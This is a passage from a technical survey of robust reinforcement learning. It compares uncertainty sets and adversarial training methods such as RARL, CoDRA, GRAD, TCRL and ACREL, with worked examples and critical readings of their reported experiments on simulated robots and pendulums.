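Errors can also be large together because they share a cause. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) model this with a few underlying factors. Each factor is a probability distribution over next states, and the transition probabilities in every state are fixed mixtures of the factors. Nature varies each factor within its own set. In their experiments, the resulting policies had better worst-case and nominal rewards than policies computed with a rectangular set.

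The improvement cannot come from the coupling itself. Grand-Clément later proved that if rewards do not depend on the next state, a factor set has the same worst case as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The worst choice for each factor is the one that leads to states with low value, and which states those are does not depend on the current state. The same choice is therefore worst everywhere, so requiring all states to share it does not change the worst case. The 2018 experiments must have used a different rectangular set for comparison. The result does not cover the ferry in the tidal stream, which earns its fare only if it reaches the other side. When rewards depend on the next state, finding the worst case can be NP-hard even with a single factor.

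Kumar and colleagues also propose a way to compute the worst case over their ball. Splitting the shared limit into a separate limit for each state and action gives a rectangular set, and the ball is the union of these sets over all possible splits. Finding the worst case then means finding the most damaging split. Their algorithm evaluates a given policy by repeatedly halving an interval that contains the worst-case loss. Each round requires computing how far a matrix can stretch a nonnegative vector of limited length. This is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices, and they solve it approximately. They show that the earlier hardness proof does not carry over to norm balls, which leaves open whether a fast exact method exists. In their tests, the algorithm clearly beat random sampling. A standard local optimiser did slightly better than the algorithm on average but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution.

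## Agents trained against an adversary that applies forces

The ferry company could list its states and work backwards from the last day, but a walking robot's states can't be listed because its joint angles and velocities can take any value. Engineers often use deep reinforcement learning instead, training a neural network, called the agent, by trial and error in a simulator. The network reads the state and outputs motor commands, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward.

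An agent that does well in the simulator may fail on the real machine, where masses and friction differ and people bump into it. One remedy is to train a second network, the adversary, which pushes the simulated machine to lower the agent's reward. The adversary has the role of nature in a robust MDP. The agent learns to withstand the pushes it meets in training, so the limit or penalty on the adversary's force strongly affects which disturbances it can handle.

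### A cap on each push

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method now known as RARL. At every step, the agent and adversary networks both observe the state and act at the same time, and the adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent trains for some rounds while the adversary stays fixed, then they switch, and the cycle repeats. If the adversary never changed, the agent could learn to counter only that adversary's behavior.

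The adversary pushes at places where the agent has no motor, such as the middle of a pendulum or the foot of a one-legged hopper. The designer sets the maximum force it can apply. If the maximum is zero, RARL reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and if it is too high, the adversary can always prevent the agent from doing its task. Pinto and colleagues originally aimed to raise the average reward over the worst few per cent of conditions. They treated the maximum force as analogous to that percentage, although it does not determine a percentile.

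RARL uses a peak bound, because the force limit applies to each step separately and the adversary incurs no penalty for using force. The adversary may push at full strength at every step and may reverse direction from one step to the next. The set of allowed force sequences is also rectangular, so neither network has to track how much force the adversary has used.

RARL differs from ℓ1 control because its reward adds up over the whole run instead of recording the worst moment. For a linear system with squared error as the cost, RARL combines a peak-bounded input with an energy measure of the output. The exact gain for this pairing is NP-hard to compute for a matrix. The adversary searches for a damaging force and may miss the worst one.

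Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents for each of five simulated tasks and compared them with agents trained without an adversary. With no disturbance at all, RARL agents earned more on average in the four harder tasks. Comparing only the best agent of each kind gives a more mixed result:

| Task | Best agent without adversary | Best RARL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |
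| Half-cheetah (a two-legged runner) | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For the hopper and the swimmer, the higher average must come from better typical runs, since the best run was slightly worse.

Pinto and colleagues tested robustness in two ways. In one test, they froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it, and the RARL agents did better, as expected of agents that had trained against similar opponents. In the other, they changed the machine's mass or the friction of the ground without any adversary, and the RARL agents kept more of their reward for most combinations. The adversaries also learned some sensible tactics. When the cart was moving and the pole stood upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so that it would fall unless the cart sped up further. A push the other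 way would have been less effective, because the agent could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

### The older method charged for force

Pinto and colleagues describe their problem as an H∞ problem and their method as an extension of an older one. In 2000, Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, had trained an "actor" against a "disturber" whose force w changed the reward r to

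r + γ²·|w|².

The actor earns extra reward for withstanding a large force, and the disturber loses the same amount. As in the last section, this penalty replaces a limit on total energy. RARL dropped the penalty and relied on the cap on force, so it uses the two-player game from H∞ control without the energy measure that defines the H∞ disturbance set.

The penalty per unit of disturbance energy, γ², must be large enough. If a force of energy E adds kE to the cost, the disturber's net gain is (k − γ²)·E. When γ² is below k, the disturber always gains by applying more force, so the game has no finite value. Morimoto and Doya accordingly warn that their equation has no suitable solution when γ is too small.

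They tested the method on a pendulum of 1 kilogram. For small swings, where the equations are nearly linear, the learned value function matched the solution of the corresponding Riccati equation, and the learned control and disturbance rules came close to the theoretical ones. On the harder task of swinging the pendulum up from below, an ordinary learned controller needed fewer swings than the robust one. When the mass rose to 3 kilograms and the friction coefficient from 0.01 to 0.3, the ordinary controller failed and the robust one still succeeded. This is only one changed setting, but it shows the usual tradeoff between speed under nominal conditions and robustness.

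Both groups treat errors in the simulator as extra forces. For instance, an extra kilogram on a robot's torso adds a steady weight of 9.8 newtons and a second force proportional to the torso's acceleration. A cap of 10 newtons covers the weight for as long as the robot runs, whereas an undiscounted energy limit eventually excludes it. But the second force grows with the acceleration, so no fixed cap always covers it. A bound on a ratio suits that force better, which is why Morimoto and Doya appeal to the small-gain theorem.

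### Dividing the cost by the energy

Without a penalty on the force it applies, an adversary may learn faster than the agent and push so hard that the agent stops improving. In a 2025 method applied to a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, Lee and Lee restored the quadratic penalty. The adversary's reward at each step was, in effect, the cost minus λ·|w|², and the program adjusted λ during training. A fixed λ is hard to choose because k in the calculation above changes as the controller learns. A value that is large enough late in training may be far too small at the start, when the controller is weak.

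Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, removed λ and used a ratio instead. They call the method CoDRA, for cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training. Let J₁ be the expected discounted sum of costs and J₂ the expected discounted sum of squared forces. The controller tries to lower J₁/J₂ and the adversary tries to raise it. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference,

ln(J₁/J₂) = ln J₁ − ln J₂,

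without changing which choices are best for either player. The gradients are

- for the controller's weights, ∇J₁/J₁, and
- for the adversary's weights, ∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂.

The adversary's force depends on the state, and therefore on the controller, but Lee and Lee leave this small effect out of the first gradient. The controller's update then has the same direction as in RARL but a different step size, and the ratio affects the controller only through the forces the adversary applies.

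Under the second gradient, the adversary gains from more force only when the cost J₁ grows by a larger percentage than the squared force J₂. Suppose J₁ is 10 and J₂ is 4, so their ratio is 2.5. Making every force 10 per cent larger raises J₂ by 21 per cent to 4.84. If J₁ rises to 11, the ratio falls to 2.27 and the adversary does worse. If J₁ jumps to 15 because the pendulum now falls over, the ratio rises to 3.10 and the adversary does better.

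Rewriting the gradient shows how this relates to the earlier penalty:

∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂ = (1/J₁)·(∇J₁ − (J₁/J₂)·∇J₂).

The bracketed term is the gradient for a quadratic penalty whose weight is the current ratio J₁/J₂. CoDRA therefore still penalizes energy, but the weight updates automatically as the ratio changes.

The ratio has a weakness when the cost is positive even without any force, for example because the pendulum starts slightly tilted. If that cost is c₀ and a force of energy E adds kE, the ratio equals k + c₀/E, which grows without limit as the force shrinks. An adversary could then score highly by hardly pushing. Lee and Lee's program adds 1 to each of the two averages it divides by, which in effect makes the adversary maximise

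(1 + c₀ + kE)/(1 + E).

This rises with E if k is greater than 1 + c₀ and falls otherwise. In such a loop the adversary either stops pushing or pushes as hard as it can, so it still needs a cap. A moderate force is best only if the added cost per unit of energy changes with the size of the force, as it does when a pendulum tips over.

CoDRA caps the adversary's forces at 2.5 on one test task and 5 on the other, so it allows the same forces as RARL under the same cap. Only the adversary's incentive to use them differs. Lee and Lee state that the method has no formal H∞ guarantee. Their ratio describes one controller and one adversary, whereas the H∞ norm is the largest ratio over all disturbances.

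Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on a single pendulum and a double pendulum, each mounted on a cart, and trained 20 controllers per method. A single-pendulum run always lasts 100 steps. A double-pendulum run lasts at most 200 and ends early, with a penalty of 10, if the tip drops too low. For the tests, they removed the adversary and either applied a constant sideways force of up to 6 or changed the masses. They compared CoDRA with RARL with the same cap, ordinary training, training with random masses, training with random forces, and two methods whose adversary interferes with the motor command. The table gives the average discounted cost, where lower is better.

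| Task | Test | CoDRA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | No force | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| Double pendulum | Force of 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| Double pendulum | Force of 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Double pendulum | Force of 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| Double pendulum | Lower link halved, upper link doubled in mass | 6.17 | 1.65 (motor command sometimes replaced) |
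| Single pendulum | No force | 1.91 | 0.59 (RARL) |
| Single pendulum | Force of 6 | 34.14 | 28.48 (RARL) |
| Single pendulum | Pole at a quarter of its mass, cart doubled | 16.67 | 10.44 (ordinary training) |

On the double pendulum, CoDRA was clearly better at forces up to 4. At a force of 4, it fell in 8 per cent of runs, while the rivals other than random-force training fell in 54 to 100 per cent. At a force of 6, which is above the training cap, its lead was marginal. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of the nine mass combinations, but its average cost over all nine was not reliably lower than that of random-force training.

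On the single pendulum, CoDRA was never the best method in the table, but the gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the data do not establish that it is worse than the leading rival in any of these three tests. Lee and Lee suggest that the ratio helps most where an unrestrained adversary would cause falls from which the controller cannot recover, but they leave the reason for the difference to future work. The early ending may contribute, because more force does not increase the controller's cost once the double pendulum has fallen, so the ratio favours the weakest push that still topples it. A controller probably learns more from such a push than from an overwhelming one, though no experiment has isolated this effect.

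The comparison with RARL is more informative about training than about disturbance sets, because both adversaries had the same cap. Constant forces also don't show how the trained controllers perform against a well-timed attack.

### Forces on legged robots

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, trained four-legged robots against a network that chooses a three-dimensional force from the robot's current state. The cost C is the shortfall from the maximum task reward, which the robot earns mainly by following a commanded speed and direction. With d for the force and V for an estimate of the cost still to come, training pushes the robot towards

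C_t − η·|d_t| < V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})

on average over each batch of data. This has the form of the H∞ inequality used for the tank. The robot may incur more cost than the force accounts for at a given step if it reaches a better state by doing so.

But the constraint penalizes the size of the force, whereas H∞ control penalizes its square. Under the constraint, one push of 100 newtons therefore carries the same penalty as a hundred pushes of 1 newton. This does little to discourage short, hard pushes, and a separate cap limits the force to 100 newtons. The program also keeps moving the weight η towards the observed ratio of cost to force.

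Long and colleagues prove a bound on the cost that holds if the inequality is satisfied at every state the robot keeps visiting. Training enforces the inequality only on average, and only for the current disturber's forces. The proof therefore does not guarantee the bound for the trained robot, and the evidence for its robustness comes from the tests.

The simulation experiments compared the full method with three others: one without the H∞-style constraint, one with random forces in place of the learned disturber, and one with neither the constraint nor the learned disturber. The robots had to follow a walking command on slopes, stairs and uneven blocks.

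| Test | Forces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous random pushes | 0 to 100 N, as often as the controller acts | Full method as good as random-force training on slopes, better on stairs and blocks |
| Sudden pushes | 150 N for 0.5 seconds, every 4 seconds | Full method follows the command more closely, especially on stairs and blocks |
| Deliberate attack | A new disturber trained against each finished robot | The others fail at the first attack, the full method withstands many |
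| Walking on hind legs | 100 to 150 N for 0.2 seconds, every 5 seconds | Full method falls less often than random-force training |

In the first test, the robot trained with a disturber but no constraint failed immediately on every terrain. As with CoDRA, penalizing the disturber's force seems to matter mainly because it keeps training stable.

The sudden pushes exceed the training cap by half but contain slightly less energy than the continuous ones. The squared force, summed over four seconds, is 150² × 0.5 = 11,250 for the sudden push and about 13,300 for random forces spread evenly between 0 and 100 newtons. The first two tests are therefore about equally severe by energy. They stress the robot differently, because random pushes that keep changing direction largely cancel, while half a second of force in one direction does not. For walking on hind legs, the training forces stopped at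 50 newtons, so the sudden pushes were two to three times as strong as any force used in training.

Long and colleagues also ran the trained networks on real robots. Their videos show a standing robot being hit by balls of 3 and 5 kilograms and shoved by an adult, and a robot on stairs being dragged by the leg. They show that recovery is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

### What discounting does to the two sets

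If a method applies the discount factor β to squared forces as well as to rewards, as CoDRA does, the energy of a disturbance becomes

w(0)² + β·w(1)² + β²·w(2)² + ….

For β = 0.99, the value Lee and Lee use, a constant force of 1 that never stops has a discounted energy of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the energy-bounded set no longer excludes it.

| Force | Energy | Discounted energy (β = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
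| 1 at every step, without end | infinite | 100 |
| One blow of 10 at step 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One blow of 10 at step 500 | 100 | 0.66 |
| One blow of 123 at step 500 | 15,129 | 99 |

Discounting lets the adversary apply larger forces later in a run. A discounted energy limit of 100 allows a single blow of 10 at the start or one of 123 after 500 steps. It also allows a force that grows forever, if the force starts small enough and grows by less than about 0.5 per cent per step. The adversary gains nothing by waiting, because the damage is discounted by the same factor. But an engineer who treats the limit as a bound on real forces will misjudge what can happen late in a run.

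Discounting also lets the whole peak-bounded set fit inside an energy-bounded one, because a force that never exceeds 1 has a discounted energy of at most 100. The energy-bounded set still doesn't fit inside any peak-bounded one, because its late forces can be arbitrarily large.

The discounted gain is also a weaker test of stability, because it can be finite even when the system is unstable. For the tank without a pump, discounting both sums lowers the energy gain only from 10 to about 9.5. If the deviation instead grew by 0.4 per cent per step, it would double about every 174 steps and never settle, yet the discounted energy gain would still be finite, at about 964. When β = 0.99, the same is true of any growth rate below about 0.5 per cent per step.

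Discounting does not affect a cap, since 5 newtons at step 500 are still 5 newtons, but it does change the objective. A penalty of 10 for a fall 500 steps ahead is discounted to only 0.07, which gives the agent little reason to resist a slow drift until the fall is near. The effect is milder in Lee and Lee's short runs. The last step of a 200-step run has a weight of 0.135, so a force there can be 2.7 times as large as one at the start for the same charge.

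### Blows and loads outside the training set

An agent trained with forces capped at 5 never experiences a force of 20 in training, even if such forces occasionally occur in practice. It may still withstand forces above its cap, as the legged robots did at one and a half times theirs, but the training does not guarantee this. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested large impulses on a simulated cart balancing a pole. Its agent, trained with both a stability condition and an H∞ condition, recovered from impulses four to six times the largest control input, while the other methods almost always failed.

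An undiscounted energy limit allows such blows but excludes long loads. For example, a force of 5 at all 200 steps of a double-pendulum run has an energy of 5,000. If that were the limit, a single blow could reach about 70, fourteen times the cap of 5. A steady load of 1, which the cap allows indefinitely, would use up the limit after 5,000 steps, or 100 seconds at that task's control rate. A load lasting an hour would have to stay below 0.17. A designer who trains with such a limit therefore has to test separately whether a robot can carry a parcel for an hour.

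## Perturbations that may jump, drift or run out during an episode

An adversary does not have to push the machine. It can instead corrupt the observations that the agent receives or the commands that the agent sends to its motors. A false observation leaves the machine's true state alone but can mislead the agent into a harmful action, while a false command reaches the machine directly. Most researchers limit such a perturbation p_t by its size at each step of an episode, which is one run of the task:

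‖p_t‖ ≤ ε for every t.

The norm in this condition combines the components of the perturbation at a single step, such as the errors in different joint angles. The set is peak-bounded over time, even if the norm at each step is ℓ2. The perturbation can therefore stay at full strength throughout the episode and reverse at any step, like the forces in RARL.

### A limit on the change between steps

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, objected that real winds do not reverse from one moment to the next, and that an agent prepared for such reversals may be too cautious. They kept the limit on size and added one on change:

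‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄.

They call a perturbation temporally coupled if its size is at most ε and it changes by at most ε̄ from one step to the next. In most of their experiments ε̄ was ε/5, so the perturbation needs at least ten steps to get from one extreme to the opposite one. It can still alternate between opposite values at every step, but only at a tenth of its full size. Setting ε̄ to 2ε or more has no effect, because two perturbations of size at most ε never differ by more than 2ε.

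The second limit does not restrict total effort, because a coupled perturbation can grow from zero to full size in five steps and stay there for the rest of the episode. The set therefore excludes fast reversals but includes a steady wind and a sensor that always reads too high.

Control engineers have long studied worst-case inputs with limits on both size and rate of change. For a linear system, they can find the worst one exactly with a linear program, because the output at a given moment is a weighted sum of past disturbances and both limits are linear inequalities. The small unstable plant from the earlier sections is simple enough to solve by hand when the disturbance d never exceeds 1 and changes by at most r per step.

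- With k = 1, the output is d_t − 2d_{t−1}. Since d_t is at most d_{t−1} + r, the output cannot exceed r − d_{t−1}, which is at most 1 + r.
- With k = 0.75, the same argument gives 2 + r.
- The controller with the response 1, −3, 2 removes constant disturbances after two steps. Its output is (d_t − d_{t−1}) − 2(d_{t−1} − d_{t−2}), which is at most 3r.

| Controller | Worst output, no limit on change | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
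|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.75 (H∞ optimal) | 4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| k = 1 (ℓ1 optimal) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Response 1, −3, 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The third controller is the worst of the three if the disturbance can jump and the best if it can only drift. The effect was milder in Boyd and Barratt's comparison, where a limit on the rate nearly eliminated the difference between two controllers. For the tank without a pump, the second limit makes no difference in the long run, because the worst disturbance is already a constant push.

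### Learned attackers and the true worst case

Liang and colleagues trained attackers, as RARL does, because no linear program finds the worst perturbation for a neural network that controls a walking machine. Their defence, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of agents and attackers. In each round, it trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing attackers and a new attacker against a mixture of the agents, then recalculates both mixtures so that neither side can gain by changing its own. Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD approaches an equilibrium when episodes have a fixed length and the agent has finitely many actions. The proof does not cover their test tasks, which have continuous actions.

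Liang and colleagues tested their agents on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: a hopper, a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. For each finished agent, they trained new attackers from scratch, some with the limit on change and some without it, and reported the average reward under the strongest attacker. They trained each defence ten times and used the run with the median robustness.

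| What the attacker perturbs | GRAD's lead over its rivals, no limit on change | GRAD's lead, coupled attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, humanoid | 17% | 40% |
| Observations and actions | over 20% on the humanoid | at least 10%, about 30% on several tasks |

When coupled attackers perturbed only the observations, GRAD's average reward was 45 per cent higher than the strongest rival's. WocaR-PPO, one of the rival methods, trains the agent on an estimate of its worst-case reward without training an attacker. The resulting agent kept its balance under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under coupled ones.

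In another test, the attacker had to keep its perturbation of the observations close to the average of the last ten. The table shows the mean rewards. PA-ATLA-PPO alternates between training the agent and training an ordinary attacker.

| Defence | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
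| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead over the better rival ranges from 5 per cent on the half-cheetah to 36 per cent on the humanoid. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the defence itself, because GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller tasks and 20 million on the other two, whereas the agents trained in alternation with an attacker had 2 million or 10 million. The narrower set probably does not explain the whole lead, since one rival in the observation test had also trained against a coupled attacker.

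Liang and colleagues also claim that the limit on change can make an attacker stronger. They attacked the WocaR-PPO agent under different values of this limit, ε̄. The attack was effective at ε̄ = 0.02, and the agent's reward rose as they loosened the limit further.

Every coupled perturbation also satisfies the ordinary size limit, so if one of them lowers the expected reward to 2,000, the worst case over the ordinary set is 2,000 or less, whatever reward the ordinary attacker achieved. When the coupled attacker does slightly more damage than the ordinary one, the difference could be sampling noise, because each score is an average over a limited number of episodes. Otherwise, the ordinary attacker failed to find an attack that was available to it.

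Liang and colleagues' explanation fits this reading. They argue that fewer choices at each step make a good attack easier to find, provided the smaller set still contains one. The limit on change then helps the search even for someone who cares only about the ordinary set.

The same caution applies to every robustness score from a learned attack or gradient search, including those of the force-trained agents and image classifiers in earlier sections. Such a score is only an upper limit on the true worst-case value, which may be much lower.

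Because the sets are nested, the true worst-case reward can never rise when ε or ε̄ grows. Testers can therefore easily detect some weak attacks by checking whether the measured reward clearly rises. If it does, they can reuse the stronger attack from the smaller set and report the lowest reward found in the larger set or any set inside it. The absence of a rise is only weak evidence of robustness, however. GRAD's reward hardly changed as ε̄ grew, which could mean either that the agent was robust or that the attackers failed to use their extra freedom. Only a proven lower bound on the reward could distinguish between these explanations, much as Schwenkel and colleagues reported proven bounds alongside the worst cases their search found.

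### A limit on change that grows

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, carried the idea over to constrained reinforcement learning, where the agent has to earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a threshold. Their attacker perturbs observations, and its limit on change depends on what it has already done:

ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α·‖p_{t−1}‖, with α between 0 and 1.

The limit never shrinks, and it grows after every nonzero perturbation. Suppose α is 0.1, the limit starts at ε/5 and the perturbation stays at its full size ε. After 18 steps the limit reaches 2ε and no longer has any effect. This attacker can therefore jump as freely as an ordinary one for most of a long episode.

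In the paper's main text, all attackers are confined to the same ball of radius ε, so the set is still a restriction of the ordinary one. But the attack procedure in the appendix moves each perturbed observation back to a ball of radius ε̄_t around the true one, and that radius can grow without bound. With the same numbers, a perturbation that always uses the whole radius exceeds ε after 17 steps and is more than 20 times ε after 50. If the experiments used this procedure with no further cap, the coupled attacker could use perturbations that its competitors could not.

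The defence trains a network to estimate the worst future safety cost. This cost is defined using the worst perturbation in the ε-ball at each step separately, so the estimate covers the ordinary set and ignores the coupling between steps. The printed training loss takes a minimum over actions where the definition takes a maximum, presumably by mistake, since a minimum would estimate the most favourable case. Two further terms discourage rewards that are correlated over time or whose distribution changes abruptly.

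Xu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ball and a simulated car that either circled a hazard or ran between two boundaries. The table compares TCRL with an agent trained against an ordinary attacker that tries to raise the safety cost. Lower costs are better.

| Task | Cost-trained agent, ordinary attack | Cost-trained agent, coupled attack | TCRL, ordinary attack | TCRL, coupled attack |
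|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 8.58 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 3.84 |
| Ball, run | 4.58 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 1.56 |
| Car, circle | 2.74 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 2.38 |
| Car, run | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the coupled attack, under which TCRL had the lowest cost in all four tasks, but the ordinary attack did more damage to TCRL in each of them. If we count the more harmful attack for each agent, TCRL is safer with the ball and less safe with the car. Some of these differences may be chance, because the costs vary so much between runs. With the ball, the ordinary attacker again missed perturbations that would have raised the other agent's cost from 8.58 to at least 25.32, provided that the coupled attacker stayed within the ε-ball.

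The coupled attacker was also far from the worst case against TCRL. It was meant to lower the reward and raise the cost, with less weight on the cost. But TCRL earned more under attack than without one in all four tasks, for example 1,155 instead of 1,032 for the running ball and 900 instead of 760 for the running car. Because the reward rose by much more than the cost, the attacker would have scored better on its own objective by leaving the observations unchanged, which the limits always allow. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the agent's cautious policy, but caution cannot explain why a worst-case attack would help the agent.

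### A budget that renews

An attacker can perturb the agent at every step under either ε or ε̄, but a budget over several steps restricts this. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) perturbed motor commands under a budget B for each window of H steps. The budget limits a mixed norm, in which one norm combines the perturbations across motors at each step and another combines the resulting sizes over time.

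With the ℓ2 norm in both places, this constraint bounds the perturbation's energy in each window. The budget renews when a window ends, so a steady perturbation of size B/√H satisfies the bound indefinitely. Over a long episode, the bound therefore limits average power but not total energy.

The attack program is stricter than the energy bound because it subtracts each perturbation's size from the budget, not the square of its size. The sizes within a window therefore add up to at most B, even if the planning uses the ℓ2 norm over time. Lee and colleagues compared this attacker with one that had the same total budget but could use at most B/H at each step. For B = 3 and H = 5, the second attacker could perturb by at most 0.6 per step, while the first could use all 3 in one step.

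In a simulated lunar landing with these values, only the attacker with the shared budget noticeably lowered the reward. With B = 5, the per-step attacker also had a visible effect, but the shared-budget attacker did severe damage. The shared budget was also generally more harmful on a two-legged walker and three MuJoCo tasks. The difference shrank at high budgets, where both attackers were probably doing about as much harm as they could. Spreading the same budget over ten steps instead of five usually weakened the attack.

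An attacker with a shared budget should have some advantage over one with a per-step limit, because splitting the budget evenly is one of its options. But the experiment does not show how large that advantage is, because the attackers also differed in how they planned. The per-step attacker chose each perturbation without planning the later ones, while the shared-budget attacker simulated the coming steps and divided its budget accordingly. A fair test of the two perturbation sets would give both attackers the same ability to plan ahead.

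The timing of the perturbations depended on the norm used to limit them over time. With ℓ1, the attacker typically concentrated its budget in a few strong perturbations, and in one landing episode it stopped after about 30 steps. With ℓ2, it applied weaker perturbations throughout the episode and generally did more harm. Lee and colleagues explain that the strong perturbations left the agent time to recover. In the landings, the strong perturbations tended to switch off the thrusters that slow the descent, but the agent could often fire them again before the craft hit the ground.

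In a linear system such as the tank, one large disturbance has more effect than several small ones. If the sizes of all disturbances may add up to 4, a single disturbance of 4 raises the level by 4, while five of 0.8 raise it by only 3.3. Thrusters respond differently because they have limits. Once a thruster is off, a stronger perturbation has no further effect on it, so the attacker does better to use the rest of its budget at another time.

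### A budget that has to last

In *ACREL*, Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) gave the adversary a single budget η for the whole episode. The adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a factor no larger than the remaining budget, and the new probabilities must still sum to 1. After the next state occurs, the program divides the budget by that state's factor.

Suppose a robot has a 10 per cent chance of slipping at each step, and the adversary's budget η starts at 100. The adversary can make a slip certain by multiplying its probability by 10, which reduces the budget to 10. A second certain slip reduces it to 1, and from then on the adversary cannot raise any probability. If the adversary halves the probability of a state and that state still occurs, the budget doubles, but the expected value of the next budget never exceeds the current one.

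Godbout and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Chow and colleagues to show that the best policy against a perfect adversary with this kind of budget, η, also maximises the average reward over the worst 1/η of all episodes. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk. A budget of 25 corresponds to the worst 4 per cent of episodes and a budget of 100 to the worst 1 per cent.

Godbout and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent moved at random in 10 per cent of steps. Agents trained with larger budgets took longer routes, further from the lava. The adversary used its budget mostly at the start, because the agent began right beside the lava. With a larger budget, it also lowered the probability of a random move below 10 per cent in the middle of the route, where a slip did little harm. This recovered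 some budget, which it used when the agent approached the lava again near the goal.

To compare the episode budget with a limit at each step, suppose a route has ten steps with a 10 per cent chance of a slip at each, and every slip deducts one point.

| Limit on the adversary | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|
| No change to the probabilities | 1 |
| Factor of at most 1.58 at each step | 1.58 |
| Factors multiply to at most 100 over the episode | 4.18 |
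| Factor of at most 10 at each step | 10 |

The factor 1.58 is the tenth root of 100, so the second row shows the episode budget divided evenly between the steps. An adversary that has the same total budget but can choose when to use it causes more than two and a half times as much loss. The figure 4.18 is the average number of slips in the worst 1 per cent of runs.

The last row illustrates Godbout and colleagues' objection to generous per-step limits, since the probability of ten independent slips in a row is one in ten billion. But as with the ferry's storms, a budget that assumes independent slips is too small if they share a cause, such as an icy floor.
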